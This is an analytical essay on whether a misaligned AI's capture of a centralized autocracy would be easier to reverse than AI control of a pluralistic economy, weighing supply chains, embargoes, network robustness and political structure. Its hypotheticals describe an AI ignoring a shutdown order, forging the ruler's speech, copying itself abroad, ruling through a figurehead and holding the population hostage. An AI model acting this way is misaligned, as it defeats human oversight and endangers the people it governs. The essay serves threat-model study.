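# Whether misaligned AI control of a centralized autocracy would be easier to reverse

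## What it would mean to reverse an AI's control of a state

In writing on the risks of advanced AI, loss of control means roughly that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system whose actions matter to them. Much of the debate is about how to prevent this. A smaller question is whether people could more easily undo an AI takeover of a closed dictatorship than AI control of an open economy with many centers of power. One view is that they could, because a closed dictatorship depends on imported chips, spare parts, energy and a narrow industrial base. The opposite view is that they could not, because a dictatorship has already disarmed everyone who could resist.

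A hypothetical closed state has put one AI system in charge of the police, including their cameras and armed drones; the trucks and trains that carry food and fuel; and the telephone and broadcasting networks. The system runs on foreign chips in three data centers. The ruler orders a shutdown so that engineers can install a new version. The system confirms the order but does not carry it out. The ruler's call to the chief of police does not connect, and the patrols that guard the palace have just received orders to go across the city. That evening, state television broadcasts a speech in the ruler's voice that the ruler never gave.

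A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An automated autocracy is a state without effective checks on its ruler, in which AI systems do most of the administration, surveillance and coercion. A misaligned AI has captured such a state when it makes the state's decisions and no one inside can overrule it. This could happen with the ruler still in office. If the ruler had to sign whatever the AI drafted, the AI would have captured the state through a figurehead, and foreign embassies might notice nothing for a long time.

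*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes a ruler's motive for building such a state. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and an AI workforce loyal to one person would end that dependence. It would also remove the people who might have disobeyed the AI. The report focuses mainly on humans who seize power with obedient machines, but it adds that a leader might unwittingly stage a coup with a system that hides its real goals. Such a coup could succeed for a while, until the system took power for itself. The argument assumes that AI becomes far more capable than it was in April 2025, when the report came out, and that armies and governments deploy it widely.

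In a pluralistic economy, by contrast, many independent owners, firms and public bodies make decisions and can refuse one another. If the same AI misbehaved there, a railway might stop using it while a bank kept it, and no single order would bind both.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose neighboring governments learn of the AI's takeover and try to undo it. Over the next year, they might hear that the AI is weaker, that its supplies have stopped, that it no longer controls the streets, or that people are back in charge. Any of these reports could be true while the next is false.

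Degradation is a loss of capacity through wear, shortage or damage. In the example, processors fail, one of the three data centers shuts down, and the system can monitor fewer cameras. This can happen even if nobody interrupts its supplies, because machines wear out and a slow or corrupt repair service would be enough to let the losses mount.

In a cut-off, outsiders stop the flow of chips, parts, fuel, services or data into the state. Even if neighboring states closed every port in the week of the capture, the AI's hold on the population might not change at first, because the state would have spare parts and stored fuel. The AI could also shut down television studios to keep the police network running. Much of the dispute depends on how long such reserves would last, which is an empirical question.

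Power over the population is harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, this requires a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose own goals do not conflict with those of the whole. In the captured state, the AI senses through cameras and telephones and intervenes through police and drones. It could therefore lose control of a city if residents smashed the cameras, officers ignored their assignments, or crowds gathered in more places than the drones could reach.

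Even then, the AI could keep running in its data centers and controlling the power grid and the weapons, with nobody able to switch it off. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone can be enough. It seems equally possible for an AI to lose control of a country without any human institution taking over, in which case food deliveries might stop.

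Reversal means that humans regain the power to overrule or switch off the AI that controls the state. It can happen without any of the other three outcomes. If an engineer in the example had kept a working maintenance key, they might have shut the system down an hour after the ruler's failed call, with the chips intact, the ports open and the streets quiet. The definition doesn't specify which humans regain power, so restoring a dictator would count as a reversal even though the population would have no more say than before. It therefore helps to treat control, as Chin and colleagues do, as relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level of goals.

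Some definitions of loss of control come close to ruling out reversal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus define it as having no clear path back. Read strictly, their definition would exclude a captured state that its neighbors could plainly retake. The *Playbook* instead grades events by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, though this may require great sacrifices, while a "strict" loss is permanent, as human extinction would be. The capture of one state would be bounded as long as someone could still undo it, and the disagreement over whether an autocracy would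 be easier to recover is about how persistent the capture would be.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers two cautions for judging whether a reversal has happened. First, stopping one component does not always stop the whole process. Soldiers who seize all three data centers have not stopped the AI if a copy still runs on rented servers abroad. Second, people's failure to recover control by some date does not show that they never will. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent needs to explain what blocks the remaining ways to recover control.

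### What the AI needs in order to keep running

An AI that governs a country still runs on hardware that needs upkeep. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their physical infrastructure just to keep running.

The computing takes place on specialized chips, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs). One machine may hold eight of them, together with ordinary processors, memory, network switches and many kinds of cable (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, *HardwareDx*, 2026, a paper on how Google repairs its data centers). Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked memory that few firms can make. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a narrow supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML holds a unique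 position in making the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging the chips, a small group of Korean and US companies supplies the memory, and Nvidia combines the leading processors with widely used software. A surplus at one stage cannot make up for a gap at another. Memory is scarce even for buyers who face no embargo. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency expected the HBM shortage to last at least through the end of 2027.

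A foreign chip factory may be a single point of failure for the AI's supply of new chips, meaning that losing the factory would stop the supply because nothing could replace it. But the AI could keep running on the chips it already has, so the loss would limit its future without stopping it immediately.

Losing electricity or cooling would affect a data center much sooner. According to the IEA, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027, and AI data centers must remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce. The load can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators install batteries. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the demand of large data centers at tens to hundreds of megawatts per site. The IEA's earlier guide, *Energy demand from AI* (2025), lists batteries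 and backup generators among the standard equipment, so cutting a power line would not by itself shut down the captured state's AI, at least while the generators had fuel.

Cooling can fail even where power is plentiful. In May 2026, one of Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia overheated after a cooling failure and lost power, and some services were still impaired the next morning, according to the trade outlet CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By 'Thermal Event'*. A closed state could presumably make or smuggle a pump or chiller far more easily than an advanced processor. But losing cooling equipment does damage within hours, while losing chip imports may take years to do the same.

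An AI governing a state would depend on two kinds of network. Fast optical links connect the chips inside a data center, which cannot work together on a large model without them. Other links connect the data center to cameras, drones, rail signals and telephones. If those outer links went down, the AI would keep running but lose its means of governing.

An AI that controlled a state would also depend on hardware repairs, though less than failure rates in large training clusters suggest. Wen and colleagues write that all machines eventually fail, and that each has more than 100 replaceable parts. In clusters of 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 15 to 18 minutes on average, and it often halts the entire training run because the machines work in lockstep. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would have a failure only every 25 to 30 hours. An AI that polices a country could also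 run as many separate copies, so that a broken machine would stop only one of them.

A lack of repairs would not bring quick collapse either. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes Microsoft's Project Natick, which kept servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled capsule under the sea for two years. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, partly because no staff were there to bump the equipment or pull the wrong cable. Technicians could not reach the failed servers, so losses could compound over a longer stay. Today's AI also runs on hotter, denser machines than Natick's, so the failure rate may not apply to them.

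For now, people still have to repair the computers that AI runs on. The HardwareDx system uses AI to find the faulty part, and it cut downtime on Google's GPU machines by 18.3 percent, but a technician carries out the fix and experts handle the difficult cases. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap cables and restart servers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss an intermediate option, in which an AI directs people through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hoped that nobody would put up with it, but people in a police state controlled by an AI might have little choice.

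Until AI is self-sufficient, meaning that it and its machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labor, this need for workers links the physical side of the problem to the political side. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. But an AI in that position has to keep its electricians and technicians at work. If it lost its power over them, its machines would degrade as a result, whereas a blockade aims to degrade the machines first so that the AI loses control.

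### The comparison

Whether AI control of one state is easier to reverse than control spread across many firms and agencies may depend on whether "easier" means more likely to succeed, faster, or with fewer deaths. These need separate answers because a blockade that wears the AI down over five years might be more likely to succeed than a raid but kill far more people. The comparison should also hold the AI itself constant. Comparing a mediocre system in a poor dictatorship with a brilliant one in a rich democracy would reveal more about the effects of wealth than about those of political structure.

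Sienicki and Sienicki name six things that affect whether people can intervene against a dangerous AI process: whether they can locate it, observe what it does and isolate the relevant parts, whether anyone has effective authority to act, how far important functions depend on it, and whether an independent fallback exists. In the invented case, the system is easy to locate because it occupies three buildings, but nobody inside the country has effective authority to act, and the food supply depends on the AI with no fallback. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that an AI would need to manipulate only one person to take over a dictatorship. A pluralistic economy has owners, courts and regulators with their own authority, and competitors who might fill a gap. But the AI there may be running in thousands of places, and its owners may not want to give it up. Even an organization with the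 legal right and physical means to switch a system off may have no workable alternative to it.

People may also lose control differently in the two settings. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It also contrasts an open, rapid takeover with a slow accumulation of weaknesses. The ruler's unanswered call is an example of active, sudden loss. An open economy seems more exposed to passive, gradual loss, where there may be no single moment when anyone notices that something has gone wrong. But either kind could occur in either setting. For example, a dictator who stops reading what he signs has lost control passively.

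No misaligned AI has captured a state, so the evidence is indirect. Records of hardware failure help estimate how fast the AI's capacity would decline, although they come from operators who can order replacements. Figures on chip production and trade show which autocracies a cut-off could hurt. Embargoes and the collapse of foreign support show how closed states have coped without fuel and spare parts, but those states were run by human officials, who can defect. Cases in which leaders were removed help show whether a centralized state can outlast its center, although an AI, unlike a dictator, could have backup copies. Progress in robotics and factory automation helps estimate how long the AI would need imports and human workers. For pluralistic states, the closest evidence comes from firms and public bodies that already depend on AI and have had to do without it.

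## The case that a captured autocracy is easier to reverse

An AI that has captured a closed state can silence everyone inside it, but it has no power over a chip factory in Taiwan or a fuel terminal in a neighboring country. The optimistic view builds on this. Outsiders stop the supplies, the AI weakens, and people take the state back. Nobody seems to have published a full statement of this case. Its parts lie in separate writings on AI systems that still need human industry, on sanctions and sabotage, and on how complicated systems fail. Assembled from those parts, the strongest version has five premises:

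1. The computers that run the AI, and the police, drones and networks through which it governs, sit inside borders that outsiders know.
2. To keep running, the AI needs things that nobody inside those borders can make.
3. Only a few foreign suppliers provide those things, so a handful of governments can stop the flow.
4. The rest of the world is intact, and it can cut the country off without wrecking its own economy.
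5. Shortages reduce the AI's power faster than the AI can adapt to them.

If all five are true, outsiders can weaken the AI until people can overrule it or switch it off. Weakening the AI does not by itself end its control, so the case also assumes that soldiers, officials or foreign troops will take over the data centers once the AI can no longer watch and punish everyone who tries.

Chips also wear out in democracies, so the premises support this case only if they apply more strongly to the autocracy than to a pluralistic economy, and some meet that standard better than others.

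### Known borders

Plans for dealing with a rogue AI often assume that it could be anywhere. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the US research organization RAND ran four times, in which players acting as the president's senior security advisers had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three things one government could do at short notice against an AI distributed around the globe: set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area, shut down the global Internet, or use a specialized AI to fight the rogue one. According to a Vox article about this work, the options are so drastic because models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers,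 and an AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to other servers, so stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the Internet.

Outsiders have less destructive ways to fight an AI confined to one country. They can close the country's ports, cut its data cables or, at worst, bomb a few buildings, and most of the damage falls on that country.

This advantage shrinks if the AI has copies abroad. Outsiders might still free the country, because a copy on a rented server elsewhere can't command the police without a working link to them. But the outsiders would face both a hostile state and the distributed AI that Vermeer describes. An AI that ruled through a figurehead might also keep receiving chips for years.

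### Inputs that the country cannot make

The clearest argument that the AI would depend on people comes from a post by the research group AI Impacts about a more extreme scenario, in which an AI kills everyone at once. The post argues that in something like today's economy, the AI would probably be destroying itself too. People run the power plants that supply its electricity, and those plants have many parts that break and need replacing. GPUs last about five to seven years. The supply chain for new ones is narrow, and it is hard to copy because much of the necessary knowledge is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship.

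The post considers several ways the AI might get around this problem. It might work out how to run the whole chain by itself, but without practice it would be risking its future on skills it could not be confident in. Robots with hands as good as human ones would not be enough, since most people have such hands and still can't do these jobs. If the AI practiced first, people would have a much better chance of noticing, because it is easier to see that an AI is manufacturing semiconductors than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. It might also enslave or persuade the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, and they live in many countries. The post concedes that none of this would restrain an AI with no long-term goals, though such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

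An AI that rules an autocracy has no need to kill anyone, so only part of this argument carries over. The AI can order the people who run the country's power plants to work, but the chip engineers live abroad. The point about persuasion becomes stronger, because an AI that controls one population completely may still have no hold on the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean firms it relies on. It could buy from them, but only while they were willing to sell or did not know who the customer was. The point about detection becomes weaker, because it is normal for a government to want a chip factory, and people in a police state are not free to report anything strange about who manages a new one.

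In a comment on the AI Impacts post, a reader agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but complained that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies. That criticism seems fair, and it applies more strongly to an AI that controls a whole state. Such an AI could stockpile spare parts before anyone suspected it. It could also reserve its best processors for the police and return the tax office to paper records.

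Complete independence is much harder. According to the online essay *one does not simply replace the humans*, an AI would have to control every step, from silicon mining and chip manufacturing to metal casting and final assembly, to mass-produce complex machines without people, and this takes time however clever the AI is. If it did this with one country's resources, an embargo would not hurt it, so outsiders would have to use force or give up. If it could make everything except advanced chips, the case for easier reversal would still hold in a narrower form, but would depend entirely on how long the old chips lasted.

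### Few suppliers, and what a second source is worth

A simple calculation shows why a long list of essential inputs is dangerous. Suppose that the AI needs ten things, such as processors, memory, transformer parts and diesel fuel, and that each has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten last is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

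So a system whose parts are each fairly safe has about a 65 percent chance of running short of something essential. If every input instead has two independent sources, each with the same 90 percent chance of lasting, an input fails only if both sources fail. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so the chance that all ten inputs last rises to 0.99^10, or about 90 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much an alternative source matters. With single sources, the chance that nothing runs out over five years is about half a percent. With two sources each, it is about 60 percent if the AI can replace any lost source by the start of the next year, and about 16 percent if it can never replace one.

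The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that sources fail independently. If half of each source's 10 percent risk comes from events that stop both sources of an input together, such as a fault in a component that both suppliers use, the chance that all ten inputs last a year with two sources each drops from 90 percent to about 58 percent. A blockade is worse still, because it can close every route for every input in the same week. But shared risks can also help the AI, because a long list of needs is most dangerous to it when each can fail separately. If all ten inputs come through one port, and a 10 percent risk of its closure is the only threat to them, there is a 90 percent chance that all ten last.

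The same multiplication works against the outsiders. Suppose an embargo succeeds only if every supplier keeps to it, and each government has a 90 percent chance of doing so for a year. The embargo then has an 81 percent chance of lasting the year with two governments, and a 59 percent chance with five. If many countries can supply an input, one of them will probably sell it, and the embargo will only raise the price. The case therefore relies heavily on chips, which have few suppliers, and less on pumps or copper wire.

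### Does a centralized state fail like a network with hubs?

The people who plan a blockade choose what to stop, and a system that copes well with accidents may cope badly with deliberately chosen targets. The best-known demonstration comes from a physics paper, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which uses two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. In the random network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, and most nodes ended up with roughly the same number. The other, a scale-free network, grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few hubs with very many links and a large number of nodes with only a few.

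The researchers then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the nodes that remained. Removing 5 percent of the nodes at random didn't change the average path length in the scale-free network, because most of the nodes removed hardly mattered. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the random network, it made little difference which nodes they removed, because none was much more important than the rest.

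The same pattern appears in real data. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random had no effect on path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it. When about 3 percent had been removed this way, starting with the best-connected, the map broke into isolated pieces. In a sample of 325,729 web pages, removing the 6.7 percent with the most outgoing links broke the network apart.

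The break-up points for the two artificial networks are less certain. The paper gives 28 percent for the random network. But *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, gives the break-up point of such a network under random losses as 1 − 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, that is 75 percent. *Nature* also printed an *Erratum* to the original paper in 2001.

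It is tempting to think of an autocracy as a network with hubs, which can absorb scattered breakdowns but would collapse if outsiders took out a few power stations and data centers. There are several reasons to doubt this, and one of them comes from the Internet itself. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, looked at the physical routers that pass traffic along. In Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, routers in 11 cities formed a sparse mesh with no hubs at all. Routers with many connections could exist only at the edge, where the loss of one affects local users and nobody else. (Albert and colleagues had mapped the links between separately run networks, not between routers, so the two papers don't describe quite the same thing.)

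Doyle and colleagues also compared toy networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were connected differently. The one that resembled Abilene could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one built around central hubs. Engineers who have to pay for cables and keep traffic moving therefore have good reasons to avoid central hubs, and an AI designing a state's infrastructure would presumably know this. A government can also prepare for the loss of its central command, as Iran did when it organized its Revolutionary Guards into provincial commands.

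Counting links is a poor way to find a network's most important parts. Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005) argue in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* that the best-connected nodes of a real network are not necessarily its most vulnerable points, and that its most important weaknesses come from features only indirectly related to connections. In a state, a ministry might deal with every factory and still be replaceable within a week, while a workshop with a single customer might make the only valve that fits the cooling system.

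Gross and Barth (2022), in *Network Robustness Revisited*, count the 2000 paper among the founding works of network science, but write that the caveats to its famous result have received much less attention than the result. Their rule of thumb is that a randomly wired network holds together if following a link to a new node leads, on average, to more than one further link. They add that exceptions are easy to invent, such as a network that averages 100 further links but has no large connected part. The connections within a state are not random, so there is little reason to expect the rule to apply to it.

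The model also leaves out changes over time. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* notes that the tests were static, and that losing a busy router can shift its traffic to others that cannot handle it, which may then fail too. In a captured state, a blackout could similarly shut down a second power station by stopping its cooling pumps. Such cascades would help the outsiders, but the model also omits repairs, which would help the AI. Even if the network broke up, the AI might need only a fragment with one data center, a generator and the armed drones.

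A narrower claim still holds, which is that attackers who can choose their targets do more damage than accidents do, provided they know where the targets are. They know where the important chip factories are, and because those factories are outside the country, suppliers can cut off its chips by stopping shipments, without any bombing. But AI systems in open economies rely on the same factories, so the main difference between the two cases is the cost of stopping shipments.

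### Outsiders who can afford to act

Cutting off chip sales looks considerably easier when AI has captured an autocracy, at least if the country is small and the rest of the world does not depend on it. Suppliers would lose a customer, but if they stopped selling to an open economy in which AI runs the banks, hospitals and power grids, they could bring down the economy they live in themselves.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers when a threat to cut off an AI would work. Its example is a very capable AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. People are not strong enough to take away its ability to steal, but their governments can punish it by limiting its electricity and computing power or revoking its Internet access. If the AI believes they would do so, buying becomes its best way to get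 zinc, and even this AI obeys the law. It steals only if the threat is not credible, for example because the punishment would hurt people more than the theft does.

The model is about restraining the AI, and its implications for reversing the AI's control are mixed. A credible threat might persuade the AI in a captured state to leave its neighbors alone, pay for its imports and honor its treaties, but the AI would still be in charge. Good behavior abroad would be a sensible strategy for it, because foreign governments weigh the cost of an embargo against the harm they expect to suffer themselves, and the people of the captured state have no say in the decision. Those governments may be able to act but decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

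Governments might be more willing to intervene if they feared what the AI would do next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, escalating from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. These threats are meant to stop a rival from building a dangerous system, which is easier than removing one that already commands an army. But the methods would be much the same, and a government that had planned for one could adapt its plans to the other.

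The rest of the argument is much weaker if the outside world is not intact or cannot risk acting. The captured state might export oil that its neighbors need, or have nuclear weapons that the AI would then control. Other governments might have put the same AI in charge of their own ministries. The AI would still be inside known borders and short of parts, but nobody would be able to use those weaknesses against it.

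### Shortages against adaptation

The last premise is about speed. The most relevant scenario is in Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Turchin argues that an AI could destroy humanity without vast superintelligence or microscopic self-copying machines if it took over one country first. It would gain power through manipulation and human helpers, perhaps as the secret adviser to a ruler, which Turchin thinks would suit North Korea. Robots would then build more robots until the AI no longer needed people. Only then would it attack the rest of the world, with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

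Turchin calls the building period the time when the country is "most vulnerable to external strikes." Ordinary factories and robots are visible, so outsiders could attack them before they were finished. The AI would need constant electricity and would still depend on a few data centers, which airstrikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes or power cuts could shut down. Building chip factories would be the main difficulty. Turchin guesses that this stage might take around a year.

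In the same scenario, the AI would protect itself by ruling through human figureheads, building underground, and hacking targets abroad to slow rival AIs and hide its robot economy. Turchin also points out that the delay would give other AIs time to take over other countries, so there might soon be no intact outside world to carry out the strikes.

If Turchin's guess is anywhere near right, a chip embargo would be far too slow. If GPUs last five to seven years, the figure in the AI Impacts post, most would still be working when the robots were ready, even if the embargo began on the day of the capture. But Turchin gives no calculation to support the guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy. The AI would need much less than that to stay in power in one country, just enough spare parts and working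 chips to last until the governments blockading it gave up.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar race, in which sabotage works as a deterrent only if countries can detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one of them could secretly exceed the permitted level. The paper calls the time a country would need to do this "breakout time". For a captured state, the equivalent is the time between the capture and the point when the AI no longer needs imports. Before then, outsiders have to notice the capture, agree that it has happened, organize the cut-off and wait for the shortages to take effect. A long delay in noticing could use up most of that time.

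To succeed before the AI adapts, outsiders would probably need to cut off supplies that run out within days or months, such as imported fuel or electricity, or destroy data centers and power stations. Even severe shortages may not be enough, since Cuba's government survived the loss of Soviet fuel in the 1990s. If the AI adapts first, the embargo may have made matters worse by giving it a strong reason to put its remaining chips and workers into building the factories it lacks. It would have had little reason to hurry toward independence if it could rely on trade.

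## The case that a captured autocracy is harder to reverse

The case for easier reversal relies on outsiders, on the assumption that people inside the country can do little until shortages have weakened the AI. The opposite case also starts from how little those people can do. In an open society, some of the people who object to a misaligned AI have the legal authority to stop using it, and others can at least publish what they know. A dictatorship has already taken those powers away from almost everyone but the ruler, so if an AI controls the ruler, there may be nobody who can take the state back.

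### How an AI would gain control of a dictatorship

In his book *Nexus* (2024) and an essay for *WIRED*, Harari makes the best-known argument that dictatorships are especially exposed to AI. He treats political systems as information networks. He told Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that all information in a dictatorship is supposed to flow to one hub, where one person makes the decisions. In a democracy, much of it passes between companies, associations and private individuals without reaching the capital.

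In *Nexus*, Harari concludes that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield." In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In an authoritarian system, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual." He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

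Paranoia could also protect a ruler, since someone who trusts nobody may not trust an AI either. Harari seems to hope so, because he advises dictators not to adopt AI too quickly.

Harari went further in a 2020 conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, which Barmé (2020) published in *Viral Alarm*. He imagined that the Chinese Communist Party let an algorithm appoint its local officials. The algorithm tracks all 80 million party members and learns from experience, and soon nobody in the party understands its choices. When the Politburo, the party's top leadership, decides this has gone too far, it is too late, because the algorithm has already appointed everyone lower down. An algorithm would have to win the trust of millions of people instead of a handful to take over a democracy in this way.

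Here Harari does claim that the loss would be irreversible, though he offers the story as a plot for a science fiction novel. It isn't obvious why it would be too late. The officials owe their jobs to the algorithm, but they are people, and they might well obey if the Politburo told them to stop using it. Regaining control would be harder if the algorithm had promoted people who would side with it, or if nobody remembered how to run the party without it. In the same conversation, Harari says that a bias in computer code is easier to correct than a human prejudice, because someone can find and change it. That would help the Politburo as long as its engineers could still access the code.

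Apart from this story, Harari's argument is about how easily an AI gains control, and that control may be just as easy to lose. Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard, became the most powerful man in Rome while Tiberius lived on Capri. In the year 31, Tiberius sent the Senate a letter denouncing him, and Sejanus was dead by the end of the day. If controlling one person is enough to control the state, anyone who can reach that person might reverse an AI's takeover as quickly as it happened.

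### A state can be easier to recover and still more dangerous

The chance that people permanently lose control of a state to an AI combines two separate chances:

chance of permanent loss = chance of capture × chance that a capture is permanent

Suppose that an autocracy has a 10 percent chance of capture and that 40 percent of such captures are permanent. Suppose also that a pluralistic economy has a 4 percent chance of falling under a misaligned AI's control, and that this would be permanent 80 percent of the time. The results are:

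- autocracy: 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percent
- pluralistic economy: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2 percent

All four inputs are invented. In this example, AI control of the autocracy is much easier to reverse, but the autocracy is still more likely to be permanently lost. Even if AI control of the pluralistic economy were always permanent, its chance of permanent loss would only rise to 4 percent, the same as the autocracy's. So Harari could be right that dictatorships are the weakest spot even if the optimists are right that a captured dictatorship is easier to recover. A government deciding where to focus prevention would need to know both the chance of capture and the chance that capture would be permanent, but once an AI has captured a state, only the chance of permanence matters.

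The comparison can also mislead if the AIs differ in strength. Suppose weak AIs can capture only autocracies, and people always reverse the takeover, while strong AIs can capture any kind of state, and people never reverse it. People would then recover autocracies more often than pluralistic economies even though political structure made no difference to reversal, because only strong AIs could capture the pluralistic economies.

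Anyone who argues that a captured autocracy is harder to reverse has to explain what would keep the AI in power after the capture. There are several possible explanations.

### Nobody inside who can notice or object

Courts, newspapers and opposition parties look for mistakes by the people in charge, and Harari calls them self-correcting mechanisms. Tang suggested a similar check on AI, in which people compare recommendations from several AI assistants so that the others can warn them when one stops serving its user. Forethought applies the same idea to governments and armies, where AI systems from different developers could monitor each other. This stops working if one developer is far ahead of the rest. Even audits become unreliable then, because the AI systems that carry them out may have the same hidden loyalties they are supposed to find.

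An automated autocracy would also make it dangerous to ask questions in private. Harari told Spotmedia that Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, and that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime still couldn't keep track of everyone all the time. Phones, cameras and drones could do this far more easily, with AI analyzing the recordings. His example is Iran, where facial recognition cameras identify women who drive without a hijab and the state may confiscate their cars. The same cameras could identify officials who meet after work to discuss why they can no longer reach the ruler.

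But the lack of critics is bad for the AI too. Harari told Gardels that AI is very fallible, and that a highly centralized system run by AI would sooner or later make some terrible mistake with no mechanism to correct it. In his account, the lack of such a mechanism is why the Soviet economy kept getting worse until it collapsed. An AI that believed forged harvest figures might cause a famine that starved its own technicians. However, Harari also describes the hypothesis that AI could make central planning work, because the large amounts of information that overwhelm human planners improve AI. And a famine might not end the AI's control, since the AI could survive it with most of its police drones intact.

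Some dictators also have independent sources of information. Many divide their security forces so that each part can watch the others, and a suspicious ruler might do the same with AI. If the ruler used two systems from different developers and one became misaligned, the other might report it. This would give the ruler some of the protection that a pluralistic economy has, but only if the ruler believed the right system.

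### Rule through a figurehead

An AI may have no reason to announce that it is in charge. In the conversation that Barmé published, Harari describes a prime minister whose algorithm warns of a huge financial crisis and recommends a response, but adds that a human brain can't follow the reasons. The algorithm makes the important decisions even though the prime minister is still officially in charge. SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* notes that subordinates have often controlled rulers by isolating them, and that an AI could do this by dominating the flow of information to them.

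Foreign governments would have no reason to impose an embargo until they noticed the takeover, and the AI could use that time to stockpile supplies. Even if they became suspicious, they would find it hard to prove that an AI was in control, because autocrats also change policy abruptly on their own, and a ruler who denied being a puppet might sincerely believe it.

Ruling through a figurehead also restricts the AI, because it has to keep the ruler convinced. That may be difficult if it wants to move half the national budget into robot factories. As long as the police and the army still take orders from the ruler, a foreign envoy or a frightened minister who reached the ruler with good evidence might end the AI's control in a single conversation. Harari's argument then applies to outsiders too, since they also need to persuade only one person. The AI would try to intercept either of them,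 and it might stop depending on the ruler as soon as it could.

When the human ruler dies, the AI would also have to win over a successor, who might bring other advisers, or hide the death and broadcast speeches in the dead ruler's voice. In a democracy, it would have to win over new leaders more often, because elections replace them every few years, and a death would be harder to hide, because journalists expect to question the leader in person. An AI could rule through a figurehead in either system, but probably for longer in a dictatorship.

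### The population as hostage

An AI that controls food, heating and hospitals can make its own population suffer for anything that outsiders do. It may not need to threaten anyone. Under an embargo, it could reserve the remaining fuel for the data centers and the police and leave everyone else short. Foreign newspapers would report hunger long before they could report that the AI was weakening, and the governments behind the embargo would come under pressure to lift it.

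While the AI still needed people to run its power stations, it could openly threaten to kill those it didn't need, such as prisoners, pensioners or the inhabitants of a rebellious province. A threat against the workers it relied on would be harder to believe, but once the AI was self-sufficient, it could threaten the whole population.

AI might also make such threats more credible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring, suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. If a misaligned AI could do the same, it might set up a system that automatically cut off a city's water when a blockade began, and show foreign governments that it could not stop the system, so that they could no longer hope the AI would back down at the last moment.

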